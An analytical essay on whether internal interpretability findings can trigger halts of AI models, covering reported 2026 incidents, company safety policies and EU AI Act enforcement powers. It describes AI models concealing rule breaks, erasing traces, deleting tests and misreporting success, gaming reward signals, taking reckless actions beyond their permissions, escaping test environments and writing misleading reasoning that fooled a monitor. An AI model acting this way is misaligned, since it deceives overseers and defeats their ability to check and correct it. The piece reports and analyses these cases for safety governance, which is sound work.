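According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early versions of the model occasionally broke a rule and then hid it. In one session, the model was not allowed to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer. The model submitted that number without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error so the answer would not look suspiciously good.

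No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation also became strongly active as the model chose its margin of error. But the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the transcript could see the cover-up. The internal evidence was therefore most useful for suggesting that the model hadn't set out to find the answer.

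The tools were more useful in a second session, where the model got around a restriction on editing files and then removed the traces. It left a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean, and Anthropic concedes that this reason is plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and the verbalizer's output for it was "cleanup to avoid detection". From such cases, Anthropic concluded that these early versions were aware of being deceptive, even when this was unclear from what they wrote. The features alone would be weak evidence for this, since secrecy features were also active when the model openly described a workaround to a user. In this session, though, the model had also called its own method "sneaky".

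Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none in the final version of Mythos Preview. The company called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by taking them up harder climbs.

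### Why Anthropic limited the release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. It attributes this decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, rather than to the concealment findings. It also says the restriction was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Claude Mythos*, the outside blogger thezvi gives the same explanation and calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 whose developer initially withheld it from the public altogether.

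"Largely" allows for other motives, but Anthropic's conduct makes it unlikely that concealment was an important one. Its staff had used early versions of the model widely since 24 February, and a company that suspected its model had a hidden goal would be unlikely to choose the maintainers of critical software as its first outside users. Anthropic judged that the model's value for cyber defence justified risks that seemed manageable.

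It did urge partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse damage. This warning was based on the alignment evidence, but mainly on the model's actions. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Internal findings also weakened some of the evidence that the model was safe. In Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations. This is much higher than the 7.6% of turns mentioned earlier because a conversation counts if even one of its many turns shows the suspicion. Anthropic judged the rate low enough for its tests, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably complete picture of the model.

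In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic addressed this problem mainly with evidence from monitored use by its own staff, where there is no test for the model to recognise. It gave less weight to experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of tests, and had no direct evidence that these would reliably expose a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The internal finding affected which evidence Anthropic relied on but did not stop it from giving the model to partners.

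### What changed during training

Internal findings had more influence during training. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that its feature monitoring had revealed. In one transcript that the monitoring flagged, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its files for the criteria used to score its work. These corrections are the clearest published example of a developer acting on an internal signal, though staff mainly used the signal to find transcripts, where they could see what the model had done.

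Visible behaviour seems to affect how developers respond to a finding. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits and changed the training tasks so that it would not learn them again.

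In other training episodes, the model seemed to reason about a grader without writing anything about one. In one episode, it used macros despite instructions not to, and put a line at the top of its script declaring that it had not used them. The verbalizer described this line as a marker meant for potential checkers. In another, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. Anthropic published these episodes as case studies but did not test whether the unspoken reasoning had affected what the model did.

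The comparison is imperfect because the written notes had spread to tasks where they made no sense, while Anthropic found the unspoken reasoning in only a small number of episodes. The notes were also easy to fix, because an earlier checkpoint was available. But it is hard to imagine a team discarding three days of training because of a verbalizer's descriptions that nobody had yet shown to matter.

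Anthropic also created a procedure that could have blocked Mythos Preview on internal evidence. It held the model back for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent in their everyday tools. During that time, a team ran about a dozen sets of tests, including an automated audit with the model's test awareness suppressed. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

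The review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff used the model. Anthropic later explained that its automated auditor imitated very long working sessions poorly, that rare behaviours require many transcripts to detect, and that reviewers had focused on the most blatant failures because the deadline was short. A delay is useful only for the tests a team can complete during it, and one day was too short for the tests that mattered. The team in the hypothetical has three weeks, which would allow longer sessions and more transcripts.

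### The retraction after the cyber incidents

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still gave outside partners access to the model, and some of them have access to a version without cyber safeguards.

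Mythos 5 was later found to be responsible for the most worrying of the four security incidents discussed earlier. Anthropic says its testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The earlier internal finding had identified the right kind of problem, but knowing that a model recognises a transgression does not show how serious its transgressions will be.

Anthropic withdrew its July account of what the models believed mainly because of behavioural evidence. The 79% and 1% figures described earlier come from what Mythos 5 and its copies wrote, not from activations. The model described what it saw as part of the simulation for another 72% of its actions and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

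The model's answers to follow-up questions made its stated belief that nothing was real look less like an honest mistake. Soon after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and later to almost zero. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer would be a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to claiming certainty that nothing was real, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back.

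This pattern can be explained without a hidden goal. When investigators inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum biased how it read new evidence.

The interpretability results pointed in the same direction but added little, and the verdict of biased reasoning and recklessness would stand without them. Words of doubt such as "probably" registered on the template lens at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Partly because this difference was small, Anthropic concluded that internal evidence only "weakly" suggested a mismatch. In a summary that graded each model's behaviour by how worrying it was,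 Anthropic gave its most serious rating to Mythos 5's disregard of evidence that its targets were real, and the next rating down to the possible internal mismatch.

For a second model, used only inside the company, the internal evidence was partly reassuring. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of the real internet, while its own reasoning at the time had judged only 31% that way. The verbalizer's output consistently suggested rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the tools found no evidence in its written reasoning that it was deliberately withholding doubts. The model eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.

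Anthropic's greater trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers is defensible, but written reasoning had also misled the company in July. It misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems too, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. In Anthropic's tests, the system caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

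Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. Anthropic admits that a technical error exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the reward signal in 8% of training episodes, and this kind of training can teach a model to hide its thinking. The investigators got better results by comparing what the model wrote under different conditions than by trusting any single statement. Internal tools are worth developing partly because they do not depend on the model's account of itself, but in this investigation they were not yet reliable enough to justify rejecting that account.

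### What triggered the pauses of 2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when Anthropic or OpenAI stopped or withheld something, and the trigger that the company or news reports gave for each.

| When | What stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training | Notes to imagined reviewers and excessive disclaimers |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and accidental training on written reasoning |
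| April | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release | Mainly its cyber capabilities |
| July and August | Anthropic paused cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by Claude models |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | An attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models | Agents that went beyond their permitted internet access |
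| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope |

The order of events shows that internal evidence did not cause Anthropic's summer pauses. When Anthropic described them on 31 August, it had already restarted its cyber evaluations and most of its training, but was still using interpretability to investigate what the models had known. It kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them or a better monitor was ready. The company also attributed its higher estimate of catastrophic risk to the disclosures about the incidents, not to anything it had found in activations.

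News reports also point to behaviour as the reason for OpenAI's decisions. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported the August pause, which affected the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. Reports differ on what led to the September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent in a training run had got past a restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connected the pause with incidents involving OpenAI's agents over the summer.

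Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch because of what the model did in tests, without waiting for it to harm the public. This counts against the prediction that decision-makers will dismiss warning signs until a model does serious damage, although OpenAI's earlier incidents had probably made its executives more receptive. The test result was also easy to understand, because executives could see that the model had exceeded its permissions without needing a theory of its goals.

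Developers have set aside substantial product work when the reason was this clear. In the spring, Anthropic paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because its models had become attractive to attackers and its staff were using many more autonomous agents. The executives in the hypothetical might be just as willing to accept a delay if the researcher could give them an equally clear reason.

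### No known halt on internal evidence alone

As of early October 2026, no publicly known halt by Anthropic or OpenAI was based on an internal finding alone. Anthropic's corrections to training come closest, but they were repairs rather than halts, and staff could check the suspicious signals against transcripts. The public record may be incomplete, since a company could have delayed a model because of a probe result without disclosing it.

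This is what we would expect if Greenblatt is right, but it is not a strong test of his argument, because a developer that took internal evidence seriously might have made much the same decisions. None of the published findings was good evidence of a standing objective in a model that otherwise behaved well. Most concerned particular episodes, often ones where the misbehaviour was already visible. Recurring episodes with a suspected cause justify retraining, and Anthropic did adjust Mythos Preview's training several times in response to its reckless behaviour.

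Some evidence of how reviewers handle ambiguous warnings comes from monitoring training tasks, not from interpretability. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for too long. Those reviewers could inspect the tasks directly. A warning based on a feature's label would be harder to check, and a reviewer with a launch approaching would probably find it easier to dismiss.

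## Commercial pressure and commitments made in advance

A company with a launch date has decided to release its model unless somebody gives it a reason not to. In the hypothetical, the researcher who first sees the suspicious feature has to get that decision changed. Her manager can ask for another control direction, the training team can offer one of the innocent explanations, and the product team can ask what the model has done wrong. These are all reasonable responses, but each takes days to address, and the release is three weeks away. If nobody agreed beforehand how much evidence would be enough, the release date may arrive before these questions are settled, and the company would then sell the model without anyone having shown that the finding was wrong.

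### What waiting costs the company

Anthropic's finances give its executives reason to want more proof. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A three-week delay would take up more than a tenth of those six months. Openly downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. It must pay this money however well its models sell.

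The company bears most of the cost of a halt, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a misaligned model. Earlier, a halt was worthwhile when the probability of misalignment $p$ exceeded $C/L$, the cost of halting divided by the loss it would prevent. If the company gives that loss only a fraction $s$ of its full weight, it will halt only when

$$p > \frac{C}{sL}.$$

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of halting, a halt is justified above a 5% risk when the company counts all the harm, but only above 20% when it counts a quarter of it. A finding that raises the estimated risk to 16% would then justify a halt for society but not for the company. This can happen even if the executives aren't callous, because they see revenue figures every week and none of them has lived through an AI catastrophe.

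### Whether a caught escape attempt would be enough

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that catching a model trying to escape would convince its developer to slow down or withdraw it. An escape attempt is much clearer evidence than a feature with an alarming label, so if he is right, an internal finding is unlikely to convince the developer either.

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* says the simplest response to catching a model trying to escape is to stop using it, and acknowledges that readers may find this an "absurdly weak" thing to ask of a developer. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, nevertheless plans for developers who knowingly deploy *scheming* models, which secretly work against the people who made them. In the extreme case, proof of scheming has no direct value. In a somewhat better case, the developer keeps the model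 but spends a far larger share of its resources on reducing the danger.

A company could easily talk itself into discounting evidence of misalignment. A colleague could say that the model was playing a role, that the test environment was faulty, or that the behavior occurred once in many thousands of runs and retraining has since fixed it. These explanations are sometimes correct, so they are hard to dismiss in a meeting.

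The events of 2026 come close to testing this pessimism, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face. The company then accepted safety measures with real drawbacks. OpenAI says its training pause set it back against competitors, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also says that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it regularly tests the new system by having its strongest models try to break out.

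An escape did persuade OpenAI to pause, but the company strengthened its containment and went on developing more capable models, which looks more like Redwood Research's middle possibility than a shutdown. The attack also had an outside victim, which made it hard to dismiss. Anthropic's six-week delay to the pretraining of new frontier models may be a better counterexample to the pessimists. According to InfoCom, Anthropic says it made this decision independently of any security incident. Developers will evidently accept delays of some weeks for safety, but none of these cases shows that one would permanently give up a finished, profitable model.

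### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

A developer can make a commitment before it has a finding or a launch date. Greenblatt pointed out that executives may be more willing to accept the method at that stage. A useful commitment specifies which result would trigger a response, what the response would be, and who judges the result. The executives then have to decide whether the agreed condition has been met, which is easier than deciding whether their model has a hidden goal.

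A commitment also makes release more expensive. If breaking the promise costs the company an amount $K$ in lost trust, penalties or departing staff, the company will halt when

$$psL + K > C.$$

If $C$ is 1, $L$ is 20 and $s$ is 0.25, a 16% risk of misalignment adds 0.8 to the left-hand side. The promise then changes the decision if breaking it costs more than a fifth as much as halting. But that cost, $K$, is close to zero if nobody outside the company can tell that the condition occurred.

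The researcher's company might commit to act if a feature selected on one set of transcripts predicts weakened monitoring software in another set and control directions do not. It would then keep the model off safety work and delay its release until a named reviewer outside the product team accepts an innocent explanation for the result. The people who want to launch would bear the burden of proof, so nobody would have to prove that the model has a standing objective to obtain the delay.

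A company that commits to a precise trigger may choose the wrong threshold, and staff who know that a particular result would stop a launch have a reason not to look for it. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company moved away from fixed tests of dangerous capabilities in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be needlessly strict. This is a good objection to writing one feature or score into a policy, since interpretability tools change quickly, but a weaker one to agreeing in advance who will judge a finding and what happens to the launch in the meantime.

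### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had the best-known commitment of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would temporarily pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026.

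Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

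Competition is a stronger argument for releasing a model when the danger is misuse than when it is misalignment. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding one model may achieve little. But a competitor's release does not make a misaligned model any less misaligned, and two companies deploying models with hidden goals is worse than one. To justify releasing such a model, Anthropic would need to argue that staying at the frontier reduces risk by more than the model adds.

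In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently or rewrite it just before a launch. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change, because the company could have stated the condition from the start. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified in its log of policy updates that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, and it gives a researcher no commitment to cite when her executives disagree with her.

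Even the old pledge would not have directly required a halt in response to an interpretability finding, because its thresholds were based on what models could do. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Finding a hidden objective in the model could have undermined that explanation. Two weeks before rewriting the pledge, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that such judgements were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

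### What the current frameworks would do with a finding

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the procedures that OpenAI has added to it.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Could an internal finding trigger a response? | Not a halt by itself, but it could force a published analysis or weaken the required argument for safety | Not by itself, but it could count against the model in a safety review |
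| Who judges? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety reviewers, with possible review by an advisory group and oversight by a board committee |
| Does the promise depend on competitors? | The promised delays do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A model reaches it when it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible, whatever its goals. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that their models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, probably including evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive. Anthropic itself plans only to report on its models' capabilities, propensities and monitoring at this threshold. For models that automate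 AI research, it also plans alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability.

The most definite consequence is a disclosure requirement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model its own staff use poses misalignment risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. An internal finding could lead to that determination, but the company could keep using the model while it wrote the analysis.

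Anthropic promises to delay developing or deploying *highly capable* models in two situations. These are roughly models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and it has to match their level of safety. If it learns only that a rival has a better safeguard, it promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

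Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research because of what it expects from future models. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The first promise applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and no company's model has led for long. The second requires detailed knowledge of rivals' safety work. An internal finding may therefore trigger neither promise in a close race.

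Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, make the final decision on a risk report and any resulting release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose. This gives a worried researcher a second audience when commercial reasoning is likely to be most tempting.

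OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, so learning that a model has a bad goal would not put the model over a threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment in models that staff use internally, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, an ambiguous finding cannot clearly breach the framework. The competitor clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements only if overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

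OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face attack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. This is an improvement for someone with an unexplained finding, because the default is to wait for approval. How much it helps depends on how readily reviewers approve a model whose behaviour looks good.

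### Investors, reputation and staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, legal experts said that the demands of public ownership might cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its social mission, and the Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave an example close to the researcher's situation, in which founders and employees could ally to neutralise the Trust's control in a dispute about holding a model back for a couple of months of extra tests.

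Employees have reasons both to oppose and to support delaying a launch. Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, about $44 million each on average, and a delay could reduce the value of those shares. But people with that much money can afford to resign over a bad decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that recruitment rewards caution. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This would help the researcher only if staff and applicants learned what the company had done with her finding.

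A written finding could also matter in court if the model later harmed someone, since the company could hardly claim it had no warning. That prospect might make executives take findings more seriously, or make them reluctant to commission the research.

Anthropic gives dissenting employees some protection. It promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff, accept anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, and avoid agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting channel is of limited use here, because releasing a model despite an ambiguous finding may not breach the policy.

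Outside evaluators have less to lose from a delay. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models' internals during training. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four, allows OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a conclusion is unfavourable. An evaluator with such terms could tell the public that a finding exists, even if it could not show the activations behind it.

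Staff concerns became public on 24 November, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

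OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to its pretraining delay. The sources are anonymous, and their number doesn't show how widespread these views are. Their concerns seem to rest mainly on behaviour in internal tests, where models were hard to contain and sometimes wrote misleading "cover story" reasoning for their monitors. The article mentions no interpretability results. Still, if written reasoning is becoming less trustworthy, developers have a stronger reason to examine activations.

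Politicians responded immediately to the disclosure. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. A researcher whose finding is ignored by executives might get a faster response by going public, but at considerable risk to her career.

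Some of the insiders in the Axios article favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is clearly right for a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic's policy identifies heavy internal use as the most likely setting for dangerous sabotage in the near term, because a model there could influence how the company trains and tests its successors. If the researcher's company cancelled the launch but let the model go on writing monitoring software, much of the risk would remain despite the lost revenue.

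## What a regulator would need to prove

If the executives in the hypothetical decide to launch, a government could still step in. Whether it could use the researcher's finding depends on who has to prove what. A law can require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or require the regulator to show that a model is dangerous before intervening.

When the developer carries the burden of proof, an official does not have to show that the feature reveals a bad goal. She can ask what else could explain it, and the developer cannot launch until it has a good answer. If the authority carries the burden instead, the developer benefits when that question goes unanswered, and from any innocent explanation that nobody has ruled out.

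In the earlier example, a finding raised the probability of misalignment from 2% to 16%. An authority that had to show misalignment was more likely than not would lose, because raising the probability from 2% to above 50% takes a likelihood ratio of more than 49. But a developer that had to show the probability was below 5% would also lose.

The wording of the law matters as much as the burden of proof. A 16% chance of misalignment may well prove a serious risk, even though it does not prove that the model is misaligned. Interpretability researchers can therefore contribute more under a law about risks than under one about what a model has done. The European Union's powers to intervene mostly concern risks, while California's reporting duty concerns events.

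### The European Union's steps towards a halt

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but they don't need official approval before a release. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Commission statement quoted in Fortune (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, so a hidden objective in a capable model is within the Act's scope.

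The table shows the steps between a suspicion and a halt. The last column is a judgement about the kind of finding the researcher has, assuming her follow-up tests succeed.

| Step | What the authority needs | Could an internal finding be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk | Probably |
| Information request (Article 91) | A legal basis and a purpose | Yes, and the Office could ask without one |
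| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | A "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation | Perhaps, if the evaluators confirm it |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Doubtful without bad behaviour |
| Emergency block | Urgency and an apparent breach of the Act | Only if it also points to a breach |

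The scientific panel consists of independent experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* requires an alert to describe the facts and the panel's reasons, but the panel needs only grounds for suspicion to issue one. A feature labeled "concealing intentions from overseers" probably isn't concrete enough. If the feature also predicted which monitoring programs had gaps, the panel would have a specific risk to describe.

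The panel would first have to hear about the finding. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act defines these by harm, such as death or damage to critical infrastructure, so a suspicious feature that has harmed nobody would not qualify. The researcher who found it could report it through the Office's whistleblower tool. Even after an alert from the panel, the Commission may choose not to act.

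#### Access to a model's internals

*Article 92* lets the European Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves unclear whether evaluators could read activations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) largely settles the question. Evaluators may receive the model's weights and may be allowed to "inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with it, which would seem to cover both probes and steering. Their access may also match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. In that case it would presumably include the developer's interpretability tools, though the regulation does not mention them.

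The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do. This is especially useful for internal evidence, because a developer that knew which features the evaluators had examined could train against those features.

Finding suitable evaluators may be harder than getting access. The Commission must consider any contracts that an expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the past 12 months, but people who can read a frontier model's activations have often worked with a frontier developer. Goodfire, for example, now has researchers inside OpenAI. The Commission would exclude some of the few qualified people if it read the independence rule strictly, but if it read the rule loosely, the developer could easily object to an unfavourable result.

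#### From a concern to a withdrawal

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can ask for mitigation, but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't require one. Read literally, the article would make it easier to remove a model from the market than to ask for mitigation. A court would probably reject this reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough, and in practice it would want at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for mitigation.

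A 2002 EU case gives some idea of how much evidence a regulator would need. Pfizer lost its challenge to a ban on using the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed, even though scientists had not conclusively shown that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court held that authorities could act before a risk was fully demonstrated if the available science adequately supported it, but could not act on conjecture. A feature with an alarming label is close to conjecture, while one that predicts sabotage in new cases, with controls that rule out the obvious alternative explanations, looks more like the incomplete science that the court accepted.

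In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must show a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* infringement, meaning one that seems established at first sight. A model's bad goal is not in itself an infringement, so the Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed in a duty, most likely the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. This would be easier to argue against a developer that had found the feature and ignored it than against one that had never looked for it.

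A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to submit a response of up to 50 pages to the Commission's preliminary findings. Outside experts it hires can normally read the unredacted file. They would surely go through the innocent explanations one by one, and the Commission's evaluators would need a test result to answer each.

Article 93 concerns models on the market, so even a successful withdrawal would not obviously stop the company's own staff from using the model.

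### What the Commission has done with its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to volunteer access. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed" once its powers began.

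The AI Office has since used only the mildest of those powers, the power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments.

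Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that investigations can follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It is even less likely to learn of an internal finding that way, because a feature inside an unreleased model has not harmed anyone who might contact a journalist.

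The scientific panel helped write the November questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Of these questions, that one is the closest to interpretability.

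By early December 2026, neither the panel nor the Commission had announced an alert, an evaluation under Article 92 or a restriction on any model. Several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations.

The AI Office could easily make better use of its mildest power by asking each developer whether its interpretability team has found signs of a hidden objective, which features the team examined, and how it explained the results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that developers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. If executives had set aside a researcher's finding, the researcher would then have a legal reason to insist that the company disclose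 it.

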